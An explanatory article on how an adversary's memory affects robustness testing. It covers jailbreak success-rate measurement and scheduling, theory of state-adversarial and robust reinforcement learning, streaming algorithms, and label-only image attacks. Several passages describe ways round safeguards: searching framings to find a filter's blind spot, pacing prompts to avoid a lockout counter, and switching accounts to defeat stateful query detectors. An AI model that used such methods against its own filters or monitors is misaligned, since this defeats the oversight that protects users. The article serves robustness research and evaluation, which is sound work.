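# Stateful and memoryless adversaries in robustness testing

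## What it means for an adversary to have memory

Robustness testing measures how well a system holds up when an adversary tries to make it fail. The adversary may be a person, a script or a trained model. Ordinary tests use inputs from the conditions a system's builders expect, whereas in a robustness test the adversary chooses the inputs and the test counts how often it succeeds. The system might be an image classifier that should still recognise a slightly altered photograph, a game-playing agent that should cope with strange opponents, or a language model that should refuse certain requests. An input that gets a language model to comply with a request it should refuse is called a jailbreak.

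Adversaries differ in skill, in access, and in whether they remember anything, though testers often leave the last of these unstated. A script that replays a file of old jailbreaks is memoryless, because the responses to earlier prompts don't change what it sends next. A person who reads each refusal and rewords the next prompt accordingly is using memory. A system can look safe against the script and fail against the person, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of adversary was used.

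### Episodes, budgets and success rates

An episode is one self-contained run against the system, such as a game, a conversation or an agent's attempt at a task. The tester normally resets the system when the episode ends. The query budget is the number of inputs the adversary may send. The attack success rate is the share of its goals that the adversary reached, under a stated budget and a stated judge. The judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether an answer counts as a success.

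The name "attack success rate" misleads slightly, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, because the figure counts goals and not attacks. One harmful request is one goal. If the adversary tries it fifty times and gets through once, the goal counts as reached. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual version for n goals and at most K attempts at each:

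$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{some attempt } t \le K \text{ has } J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

Here q_i is the goal, y_it is the system's answer on attempt t, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

The choice of judge and the value of K can both change the result substantially. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. One of the target models had often translated the request back into English instead of answering it. In another comparison, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt led a science-fiction template by 32 percentage points under the original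 settings, but trailed it by 50 points when both attacks were limited to five responses per goal. That change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the limit alone may not explain the reversal.

### The two adversaries as functions

Suppose that at step t the adversary sees x_t and makes the move a_t. A memoryless adversary chooses its move from the present input alone:

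$$a_t = f(x_t)$$

The function f may involve fresh randomness, so the same input need not always produce the same move. A stateful adversary also has a store m_t, which it consults when it moves and updates afterwards:

$$a_t = f(x_t, m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = g(m_t, x_t, a_t, y_t)$$

The system's answer, y_t, could be a refusal, a class label, a numerical score or a page of text. The update g can be as simple as adding one to a counter or as complex as retraining a neural network.

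An influential formal model of attacks on trained agents assumes a memoryless adversary. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) defines an adversary that falsifies what an agent observes based only on the current state of the environment, so it falsifies a given state the same way every time. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) drops that restriction and lets both the agent and the adversary use everything they have seen so far. One of its small examples shows why memory would help an agent. If one state always leads to a particular next state, an agent that remembers being in the first knows it is now in the second, whatever the adversary shows it, and the adversary has to change its falsifications in response.

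Adversaries can also differ in how much they remember. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) includes an adversary whose state is a fading average of its opponent's past behaviour. Each round, it multiplies the old state by a number γ between 0 and 1 and adds the new observation with weight 1 − γ. At γ = 0 nothing carries over, so the adversary is memoryless. The effective length of its memory is 1/(1 − γ), or about 10 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

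These definitions don't fully specify what x_t contains. If a tester gives an attacking program the whole conversation transcript at every turn, f(x_t) can depend on the full history, so the program can behave like a stateful adversary without storing anything. It can't do this if it receives only the latest reply. Calling an attack memoryless therefore means little unless the tester also states what the attack receives as input.

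### Four cases that look alike

A fixed attack is a set of inputs written before the test and replayed unchanged, whatever the system answers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) criticises many evaluations of language-model defences for still reusing fixed collections of known jailbreaks, which worked against some earlier model when they were published. Building a fixed attack may involve a lot of learning. For example, an attacker can spend hundreds of steps optimising a prompt against one model and then replay the result on another. The attack is still fixed in the second test because it doesn't change in response to the second model's answers.

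Repeated sampling means making many independent attempts from the same attack distribution, with nothing learned between them. It works because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01, that chance rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. By their stricter judge, no request succeeded in the baseline run, but half succeeded at least once when they sampled 100 responses to each. Somebody who saw only the second figure might think the attacker was cunning, but it only repeated the same requests.

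An adversary with within-episode memory uses what happened earlier in the same run and loses that information when the run ends. The history-dependent adversary of Kaplowitz and colleagues has this kind of memory because it can choose its next false observation based on earlier ones in the same game. An attacker also uses within-episode memory when they notice halfway through a conversation that the model has become less likely to refuse and keep pushing the same request.

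Cross-episode memory survives the reset. It might consist of notes, a library of strategies that worked, or the trained weights of an attacking model. For example, *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) starts from a frozen library of 30 jailbreak methods and studies only the order in which to try them, with up to five attempts per harmful request. One scheduler ranks the methods by their past success rates and never revises the ranking. Another, Thompson sampling, keeps a running tally of each method's successes and failures. Before each request, it uses the tally to draw a plausible success rate for each method, then tries the methods in order of those rates, highest first. It updates the tally only after the request is finished, so everything it learns during the test carries over from one episode to the next.

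That experiment counts all attempts at one request as a single episode. Another tester might start a new episode with each new conversation, which would put the same attacker's memory in a different category. Either convention works if the test report states it. The important details are which stores the tester wipes and when. In the scheduling experiments, for instance, the tester cleared the tally for every new pairing of model and defence.

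The order of the goals can change a stateful adversary's expected score, but not a memoryless one's, because a stateful adversary's memory at each goal depends on the goals before it. Against one of the defences, the five-attempt success rate of Thompson sampling varied by 7 percentage points across five orderings of the same requests.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers often say "adaptive attack" where one might expect "stateful adversary", but the terms are not synonyms. In the older usage, "adaptive" describes how a person designs the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker has to start again from the new one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example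 Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used such attacks to get around thirteen published defences, and concluded that the attacks "cannot be automated" because each one has to be carefully tuned to a particular defence.

In the other usage, "adaptive" describes what the attack does during the test. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) calls an attack adaptive if it updates its queries in response to the model's answers, and non-adaptive if it uses queries prepared in advance. Neither kind of attack is hard to automate.

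The same attack can be adaptive under one usage and not under the other. Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, is an algorithm that improves a string of characters attached to a prompt, step by step. Kaneko and Baldwin use it as one of their adaptive attacks because each step depends on the last. Nasr and colleagues mention GCG, run off the shelf with a modest computing budget, as an example of an evaluation that is not adaptive, because nobody has fitted it to the defence being tested.

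*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack "adapted" when someone has given it the means to get past a particular defence, and "self-adaptive" when it tunes those means by itself as the system responds. An attack can have either property without the other, so withstanding one kind doesn't show that a defence would withstand the other. For example, a prompt that an expert wrote to exploit a known weakness of one filter, and then replayed word for word, is adapted but has no memory, while a general-purpose learning algorithm used against an unfamiliar filter has memory but no knowledge specific to that filter.

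### Where the state can sit

A defence can also have memory. A classifier whose answers depend only on the current image has to treat two identical images alike, even if one comes from an ordinary user and the other is the four-hundredth step of an attack. A stateful defence can distinguish these cases because it stores past inputs and compares new ones with them. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues model both the attacker and the defender as policies, each with its own state. Their defence returns a wrong label when it suspects an attack, because an open rejection would give the attacker useful information.

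The third place memory can reside is the target itself. Some agents keep a running internal summary of what they have observed, and an attack can corrupt it. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for agents that learn a predictive model of their environment, reports that false images early in an episode can affect decisions after the attack has stopped. Attacking every other frame still did substantial damage, which suggests that one clean frame was not enough for the agent to recover. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the agent's present estimate is corrupt from whether later updates keep the corruption. It also cautions that nobody has established how much of the lost performance is caused by corruption of the internal state. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026) describes a similar worry for software agents with long-term memory, where a false record planted in one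 session can remain after the session ends. An agent that reset to its initial state after each session would have lost the record.

An adversary called "memoryless" because it stores nothing can still benefit from its earlier moves if the target stores their effects. Resetting the target between episodes removes that advantage but does not erase any records the attacker keeps.

### A hundred framings

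A small calculation shows how much memory can help an attacker. Suppose a filter blocks a forbidden request under 99 of 100 framings (such as a story, a translation exercise, or a question from a nurse) and lets it through under the remaining one. The attacker does not know which framing works, and each is equally likely to be the one.

An attacker with no memory picks a framing at random every time and may repeat one it has already tried. Each try has a 1% chance of success, so the attacker needs 100 tries on average and succeeds within 50 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. Information theorists study this kind of attacker. *Guessing with limited memory* (Huleihel, Salamatian and Medard, 2017) works out the best strategy for a guesser whose guesses are all independent. *Universal Randomized Guessing with Application to Asynchronous Decentralized Brute–Force Attacks* (Merhav and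 Cohen, 2018) describes a practical case. Login systems limit the guesses they accept from one address, so a password thief spreads them over many hijacked machines, which may have no access to each other's past guesses.

An attacker that remembers its failures never repeats one, which cuts the average number of tries by about half, to 50.5. This takes hardly any memory. A fixed attack that works down a prewritten list of all 100 framings does just as well, and it only has to store its place in the list.

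Suppose each refusal also reveals which half of the remaining framings holds the blind spot, perhaps through its wording or a longer delay from the filter. The attacker puts the framings in order, tries the middle one and, if it is refused, discards the half without the blind spot. In the worst case, 100 candidates shrink to 50, then 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1, so the attacker never needs more than seven tries. The average is 5.8.

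If the blind spot moves to a random framing before every try, anything an attacker has learned is out of date, and all three attackers again have a 1% chance of success on each try. If it moves only after every tenth try, the result depends on the kind of memory the attacker has.

| Attacker | Average tries, blind spot stays put | Success within 50 tries, blind spot stays put | Average tries, moves after every tenth try | Average tries, moves before every try |
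|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random, repeats allowed | 100 | 39.5% | 100 | 100 |
| Remembers its failures | 50.5 | 50% | 95.5 | 100 |
| Learns which half after each refusal | 5.8 | 100% | 5.8 | 100 |

Memory helps an adversary more when feedback reveals more and stays accurate for longer. If the adversary is searching a hundred framings for a blind spot and a bare refusal rules out only one, remembering refusals helps slowly. Nearly all of that benefit is lost if the blind spot moves after every tenth try. If each refusal instead rules out half the remaining framings, the adversary can find the blind spot before it moves.

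Real systems show both effects. Kaneko and Baldwin found that attackers who learned from a language model's answers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer text, about a hundred when they also saw the model's numerical scores for possible next words, and a few dozen when they saw its full written reasoning. Attackers who didn't use feedback gained nothing from the scores.

In the scheduling experiments, an adversary's memory of which jailbreak methods had worked became much less useful when the defense changed. Trying methods in order of past success reached 77% of goals within five attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but only 19% with LlamaGuard, a separate screening model, in front of it. The method ranked first was no longer among the ten best. Thompson sampling, which kept updating, reached 25.4%, recovering only a small part of the loss. Where the old ranking still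 held, updating could hurt. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the unrevised ranking succeeded on the first attempt 92.0% of the time and Thompson sampling 86.2%, probably because its random draws sometimes put a weaker method first.

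## What theory proves about an adversary's memory

In the hundred-framings example, memory helped because the attacker didn't know where the blind spot was. An attacker that already knows exactly how its target will behave may gain nothing from memory. Theorists can say when this is true, but a small change to their assumptions is enough to make memory useful again.

### When memory is useless

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward R, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The model multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. The agent's policy, π, gives the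 probability π(a | s) that it takes action a when it observes state s.

A state-adversarial Markov decision process puts an adversary between the environment and the agent. The adversary sees the true state s and shows the agent a state s̃ from a set B(s) of permitted reports. For a car that navigates by satellite, B(s) might contain every position within five metres of the true one. The agent chooses its action based on s̃, but the environment transitions from s. The adversary tries to minimise the agent's total reward.

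Suppose the agent's policy is fixed and memoryless, and the adversary knows it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* gives an equation for V(s), the total reward the agent can expect from state s under the worst attack:

$$V(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

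This is a robust version of the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. For each permitted report, the adversary works out which actions the agent would take and where they would lead, then picks the report with the lowest total value. The equation doesn't include earlier steps.

The agent's policy never changes, so the adversary can treat the agent as part of the environment. The adversary's actions are the reports it sends, and its reward is whatever the agent loses. The report s̃ leads from s to s′ with probability Σ π(a | s̃) p(s′ | s, a), summed over the agent's actions. The adversary's problem is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process. A textbook theorem shows that any such process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that depends only on the present state and involves no randomness.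 Remembering the past can't improve on this policy, because the past affects future rewards only through the present state, which the adversary already sees.

The 2020 analysis covers only memoryless adversaries, but its conclusion extends to adversaries with memory as long as the agent is fixed and memoryless, because the textbook theorem compares memoryless policies with policies that use the whole history. A tester can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning to look for the worst attacker, as later experiments on game-playing agents do, and doesn't need to give the attacker a memory.

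It also means that a guarantee proved against memoryless adversaries holds against all adversaries, including those with memory. One such guarantee bounds the agent's loss in terms of how much the adversary can shift the agent's action probabilities by changing the report. This bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent can't lose more than 100 in total anyway, and the bound falls below 100 only if no permitted report shifts the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point.

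### One remembered action

The result fails once the agent has a memory of its own. Kaplowitz and colleagues show this with a two-move game. The agent first chooses A or B. Each action leads to one of two states with equal odds: A to s2 or s3, and B to s1 or s2. The adversary sees the true state and reports either that state or one particular neighbour. The agent then chooses A, B or C and receives a payoff that depends on the true state.

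| True state | Adversary may report | Payoff for A | Payoff for B | Payoff for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | s1 or s2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| s2 | s2 or s3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| s3 | s3 or s1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

With honest reports, the agent would earn 2 in s2 and 0 in the other states. Since s2 comes up half the time after either first move, the agent would average 1. If the reports carried no information, the agent's best second move would be B, which wins 2 half the time and loses 2 half the time, for an average of 0. The adversary's goal is therefore to make its reports reveal as little as possible.

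An adversary that remembers the agent's first action can make the reports useless. After A, the true state is s2 or s3, and the adversary always reports s3. After B, the true state is s1 or s2, and the adversary always reports s2. The agent therefore learns nothing from the reports and can do no better than 0. The adversary can't push a sensible agent below 0, because the agent can always ignore the reports and play B.

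In s2, an adversary should report s3 if the agent started with A and s2 if the agent started with B. A memoryless adversary has no record of which happened, so the best it can do is report s2 with some probability q.

Suppose that after A the agent plays B when the reported state is s2 and C otherwise. In s3 it always earns 0, because the adversary cannot report s3 as s2. In s2 it earns 2 with probability q and −1 otherwise. Its average after A is therefore (3q − 1)/2.

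Suppose that after B it plays B when it receives "s3" and A otherwise. It then always earns 0 in s1. In s2 it earns 2 with probability 1 − q and −1 otherwise, so its average across s1 and s2 is (2 − 3q)/2.

These two averages add up to 1/2 whatever q is, so at least one is 1/4 or more. The adversary does best with q = 1/2, which makes both equal to 1/4. If it also always reports s1 as s2 and s3 correctly, no other strategy earns the agent more than 1/4. Kaplowitz and colleagues reach the same value by dividing the adversary's options into four regions and minimising the agent's payoff in each.

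The agent can secure the 1/4 without knowing q. It tosses a coin to choose its first move, remembers the result, and then responds to the reports as above. This agent averages exactly 1/4 against every memoryless adversary, but −1/2 against the adversary that remembers the agent's first move. After A, it always receives the report "s3" and plays C, so it loses 1 whenever the true state is s2. After B, it always receives "s2" and plays A, with the same result. A tester who tried every memoryless adversary would therefore record a score of 1/4 for this agent, even though an adversary with one bit of memory can reduce it to −1/2.

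This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because the agent's second move depends on its memory of the first as well as on the report. Whether the adversary needs memory also depends on how the modeller describes the states. If the modeller split s2 into "s2 reached by A" and "s2 reached by B", and let the adversary see which one it was in, a memoryless adversary could do everything the adversary with memory does.

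### When both sides remember

Kaplowitz and colleagues also tested their method on Freeway, an Atari game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The agent made twelve decisions, each lasting 30 frames. From the normal starting position, the agent could follow a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen, so no false image could hurt it. The researchers therefore started the game from one of two similar screens, with equal odds, and let the adversary alter the opening image enough to make the agent confuse the two.

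The agent scored 0.857 with no adversary and 0.759 when both sides were memoryless. When both had memory, it scored 0.817, so memory on both sides removed about 59% of the damage. According to the paper, the agent could use its history to detect manipulation. The memoryless score is an approximation and is less precise than the score with memory, which has tight upper and lower bounds.

Memory left the agent worse off by 1/4 in the two-move game and better off by 0.058 in Freeway. Kaplowitz and colleagues say that either outcome is consistent with theory. Extra memory can't hurt a player that uses it optimally, because the player can ignore it, but when both players gain memory at once, the result depends on which of them it helps more. The Freeway experiment changed both players' memory together, so it doesn't measure the effect of the adversary's memory alone.

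Exact answers of this kind are available only for short games. On randomly generated games, every two extra decisions multiplied the computing time by 20 to 30. A game ten decisions deep, with 3.1 million states, took 2,200 seconds to solve.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* gives a three-state example in which no memoryless policy for an agent under attack is best from every starting state. In s1 the agent gets a reward of 1 for moving on and 0 for staying, and in s2 and s3 the rewards are reversed. The adversary may report any state as any other. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always stays gets a discounted total of 100 from s2 or s3 but 0 from s1, while an agent that tosses a coin at every step gets 50 from any state.

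Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that, even with memory, no policy is best from every starting point. Such a policy would have to earn 100 starting from s3 and at least 50 starting from s1. To earn anything from s1 when the reports are honest, the agent must at some point move on after a run of "s1" reports. But the adversary can show it the same run while it is in s3, where moving on loses a reward. The agent can't tell these situations apart because it remembers only its own actions and the adversary's reports. Researchers therefore have to look for the best policy for a given starting point, or for given odds over starting points.

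### Adversaries that change the environment

In robust control, the adversary changes how the environment responds to the agent's actions but doesn't alter the agent's observations. This models a controller that engineers train in a simulator and then use in a world that differs from it. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of adversary. A history-dependent adversary can use everything that has happened so far, a Markov adversary can use only the current state and the time, and a time-homogeneous adversary can use only the current state and applies the same rule at every step. The paper gives the controller the same three options and also varies what the adversary may do to the environment, which produces 36 combinations.

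In 31 of these, a single robust Bellman equation gives the best reward that the controller can guarantee. The equation doesn't depend on either player's memory, so in these cases a history-dependent adversary does no more damage than a time-homogeneous one facing the same controller under the same rules. In each of the five exceptions, the controller can use more information than the adversary. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to the controller's ability to learn how the adversary behaves.

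Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and the controller opens one door per round. If the adversary has to choose a door at the start and stick to it, a controller with memory knows where the prize is after one round and collects it every round from then on. If the adversary can move the prize between rounds, the controller can't guarantee more than half the prizes, which it gets by choosing doors at random.

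The adversary doesn't need a memory to move the prize effectively, because it knows the controller's policy and can schedule the prize's positions in advance. It only needs to know which round it is. If the rules let it place the prize by a fresh coin toss each round, it doesn't need even that, because it can use the same rule forever and the controller will have nothing to learn. The exceptions therefore depend on whether the rules let the adversary randomize in this way.

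Memory itself helps the adversary if the controller isn't allowed to randomise. Such a controller can still base its choice of door on a chance event from two rounds ago. To an adversary that sees only the present state and the time, these choices look random, so the controller wins half the prizes. An adversary that remembers the event can predict every choice and put the prize behind the other door, so the controller wins nothing.

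In these games the defender learns, so it may learn to predict an adversary that always behaves the same way. Any system that learns during a test may likewise score well against a fixed attacker because it has learned that attacker's habits, and the score won't carry over to an attacker that varies its behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend modelling the adversary as history-dependent when the real environment contains unobservable variables, because such an environment can appear to the controller to depend on the past.

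### Counting an adversary's memory in bits

Computer scientists who study streaming algorithms have asked how much each bit of an adversary's memory might add to the resources a defender needs. A streaming algorithm reads a long sequence of updates and keeps a running estimate of some statistic, using far less memory than storing the whole sequence would take. Here, each update adds or removes one copy of an item. A common statistic is the second moment, or F2, which is the sum of the squares of the item counts. If there are two items, with counts of three and one, F2 is 10.

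If someone writes all m updates in advance, the best algorithms for F2 need an amount of memory that grows with the logarithm of m. If an adversary sees every estimate, remembers everything and chooses each update accordingly, the best known algorithms need about m^0.4. For a trillion updates, the logarithm is about 40 and m^0.4 is about 63,000, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The cheap algorithms make random choices and work as long as the updates don't depend on them. Each estimate can reveal a little about those choices, and an adversary that collects enough estimates may be able to write updates that the algorithm handles badly. (Researchers who keep tuning a model against the same test data face a related problem.)

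Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal, in *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* (2026), point out that this contest is lopsided, because the algorithm must use very little memory while the adversary stores the whole history. They study adversaries with less memory. In their model, the adversary sees the algorithm's latest estimate and can generate unlimited fresh random bits. It also has unlimited scratch space for computing each move, but loses the contents after moving. It carries only k bits of memory from one round to the next. An adversary with k = 0 is memoryless and doesn't know which round it is in.

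Even a memoryless adversary can cause trouble. For example, it can insert an item whenever the estimate is zero and delete it whenever the estimate is positive. It then alternates between the two forever without storing anything, because the algorithm's output determines each move.

That stream is easy to handle because it contains only one item. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues construct a harder one, with many items present and many large swings in F2, a combination that defeats most known methods for making streaming algorithms robust. The adversary inserts random items until F2 reaches a threshold, then pushes F2 up and down by inserting and deleting copies of one more item. One bit of memory is enough to record the current direction, so the adversary can complete each swing without turning back. A memoryless adversary has to choose a direction at random at each step, and a random walk takes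 about d² steps to cover a distance that would otherwise take d. With m = 1,000,000 updates and a threshold of m^0.3, or about 63, the guaranteed number of swings is about 126,000 with the bit and 16,000 without it, up to constant factors.

### Why k bits multiply the bound by 2^k

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues design algorithms that withstand these adversaries using memory proportional to 2^k. The simplest case is an adversary that uses no randomness. Its next move depends only on the latest estimate and its persistent memory. The algorithm can limit the number of different estimates by rounding them. With a million updates, F2 can't exceed 10^12, and about 290 different values cover that range if the algorithm only has to be accurate to within 10%.

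A memoryless adversary can therefore be in only about 290 situations. It makes the same move each time it returns to one of them, so it can never use more than about 290 different items, however long the stream. The algorithm can keep an exact count of each. With k bits of persistent memory, the adversary has 2^k memory states, each of which could occur with any of the estimates, so the number of possible situations rises to 290 × 2^k. At ten bits that is about 297,000. At twelve bits it is more than the million updates in the stream, so the bound no longer guarantees any saving.

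If the adversary uses randomness, it may make a different move each time it returns to the same situation, so the algorithm can't just count the items. But the odds of each move in a given situation stay the same, so one can imagine writing a long list of random moves for each situation before the stream begins. Each time the adversary reaches a situation, it takes the next move from that situation's list, so it chooses only which prewritten list to use next.

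This helps if the algorithm's internal state depends only on which updates it has received, not their order, as it does in the standard algorithms for F2. The state then depends only on how far the adversary has got through each list. With τ lists and m updates, there are at most about m^τ possibilities. The designer takes the median estimate from independent copies of the algorithm, using enough copies to make an error on any one of these possibilities extremely unlikely. The number of copies has to grow in proportion to τ log m. Since τ is proportional to 2^k, the memory also grows in proportion to 2^k.

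These are upper bounds, so they show that an algorithm can manage with a certain amount of memory, not that it needs that much. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues leave open whether the 2^k factor could be reduced to something much smaller, such as a polynomial in k. It is also unknown whether F2 estimation needs anything close to m^0.4 against an adversary that remembers everything. The gap between 40 and 63,000 therefore reflects the algorithms known so far, and some or all of it may have nothing to do with the adversary's memory.

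The argument also depends on the algorithm having few possible answers. If the algorithm must list the most frequent items, the number of possible answers is enormous. An adversary can insert item 1 and see the answer {1}, insert item 2 and see {1, 2}, then delete item 1 and see {2}. The adversary can see the effect of its past moves in the latest answer, so limiting its persistent memory doesn't restrict it much.

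### Learning against an opponent that remembers

A defender can also try to learn from one episode to the next. Theorists measure the learner's performance by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best fixed policy would have earned. The usual version, external regret, assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the learner did, which is a bad assumption if the opponent reacts to the learner.

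Take a repeated game in which two players each earn 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. The opponent starts by cooperating and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner that always defects earns 5 once and then 1 per round for ever. Its external regret is zero, because defecting was the best reply to each move the opponent actually made. But if it had always cooperated, the opponent would have cooperated too, and it would have earned 3 per round. Policy regret takes this into account by asking what the opponent would have done in response to a different policy:

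$$\text{PR}(T) = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[V(\pi, f_t(\pi, \ldots, \pi)) - V(\pi^t, f_t(\pi^1, \ldots, \pi^t))\right]$$

Here π^t is the learner's policy in episode t, f_t is the opponent's response to all the policies so far, and V is the learner's expected reward in one episode.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that if the opponent's memory is unlimited, then for any learner there is a game and an opponent that make policy regret grow in proportion to T, so the learner never catches up. Their proof uses an opponent that remembers what the learner did in the first episode. Such an opponent could, for example, reward the learner forever if it opened with the right policy and punish it forever otherwise. A learner that chose the wrong policy couldn't undo that choice, however much it learned later.

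Limiting the opponent's memory isn't enough to make learning practical. Even an opponent that ignores the learner can force it to play a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the size of the game, if the opponent can change its behaviour arbitrarily between episodes. An opponent with a fixed rule can be just as bad if its responses to different policies are unrelated, because the learner may have to try the policies one by one. A game with two actions, ten states and five steps per episode has 2^50 deterministic policies, or about a million billion.

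Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that regret grows only with the square root of T if the opponent meets two further conditions. It must follow the same rule throughout, and it must respond similarly to similar policies. The average regret per episode then shrinks towards zero. The result holds for an opponent that remembers any fixed number of past policies, although the guarantee weakens as that number grows. The learner can therefore cope with an opponent that has some memory, as long as the opponent is regular enough for past episodes to be informative about future ones.

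The negative results describe worst cases. They prove that for any given learner, some opponent of each kind defeats it, but they don't establish how often a real attacker would behave like such an opponent.

### Where memory can pay

The theorem that memory doesn't help an adversary assumes that the adversary knows the defence and sees the true state, that the defence has no memory, and that the limits on the adversary apply to each step separately. If any of these conditions fails, memory can help, but it doesn't always.

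When the defence is unknown, memory helps the attacker during the search, as it did with the hundred framings. Once the attacker has identified a memoryless defence, it has nothing more to learn about it, and an attacker with no memory would do just as well if someone told it what the defence was.

When a defence has state, an attacker can benefit from keeping track of it. Suppose a filter locks an account after three suspicious prompts in a row and gives no warning. An attacker that counts can repeatedly send two suspicious prompts followed by a harmless one without ever being locked out. A memoryless attacker that sees only the latest reply has to choose between the two kinds at random. If it sends suspicious prompts at the same average rate, two in three, it has only about a 0.4% chance of getting through 30 prompts without a lockout. If it could also see the filter's counter, it could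 avoid lockouts without memory, because its current input would include the count.

An adversary can also need memory when the defence has none, if some of the state is hidden from the adversary. The adversaries in state-adversarial models see the true state, which most real attackers cannot. For example, an attacker tampering with a robot's camera might see only the camera's images. If two corridors look identical, the attacker has to remember which way the robot turned to know which corridor the robot is in, and therefore which false image would do the most harm.

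Finally, an attacker may have a budget for the whole episode. Suppose it may attack only once in two steps, and at each step an attack would reduce the agent's reward by either 1 or 3, with equal odds. An attacker that knows which step it is on should attack at the first step if the damage is 3, and otherwise at the second step whatever the damage is, which does 2.5 damage on average. An attacker that knows only the damage available now does best by attacking only when that damage is 3. This does 2.25 damage on average, because a quarter of the time no 3 appears and the attack goes unused. With a longer episode and a larger budget, the attacker would also have to remember how many attacks it had left. Some models limit how much each falsification may differ from the one before, so the attacker has to remember its last falsification to know which ones are allowed next.

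## Image classifiers and detectors that watch for repeated queries

Most attackers don't know exactly how an image classifier behaves, so they have to find out by sending it images. They are looking for an adversarial example, an image changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough that the classifier gets it wrong. In a decision-based attack, the classifier returns only a label, so the attacker never learns how close an image came to getting a different one.

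### Searching with nothing but labels

Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a dog that the classifier labels "cat". HopSkipJumpAttack, or HSJA, starts from a photograph of a cat that the classifier already labels "cat". It submits an equal blend of the two photographs. If the label is still "cat", it moves the blend closer to the dog, and otherwise it moves back towards the cat. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten queries locate the point where the label changes to within about a thousandth of the distance between the photographs.

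HSJA then sends many copies of this borderline image, each with a little random noise, and records which ones the classifier still labels "cat". Comparing the noise that kept the label with the noise that changed it gives a rough direction in which the image becomes more cat-like to the classifier. The attack moves the image in that direction, blends it back towards the dog image and repeats the process. Each round usually produces an image closer to the dog image.

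HSJA needs within-episode memory, because each query depends on the current image and on earlier answers. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. They measured the distance between two images as the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. The average distance between the starting image and the image under attack was 20.01. It fell to 3.42 after 1,000 queries and 0.41 after 5,000. With a success threshold of 3, HSJA succeeded in all 100 test episodes.

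The method also makes the attacker easy to spot. The ninth and tenth blends differ by a thousandth of the original gap, and the noisy copies differ from one another only by their noise. Ordinary users rarely send hundreds of nearly identical pictures, so a defence that stores past queries can check for this pattern.

### Storing past queries

Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed the first stateful defence against these attacks in 2019. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. A neural network turns each image into a short list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The detector compares each new list with the ones it has stored for the same account. If the average distance to the k nearest stored lists is too small, it blocks the account.

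This assumes the defender can link an attacker's queries to one account. The detector can't act until it has k queries to compare, and a new account starts with none. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with k = 50. Six ordinary attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of images just by switching accounts after each ban. HSJA needed 1,063 queries and 21 accounts, while the Square attack needed 67 queries and two accounts.

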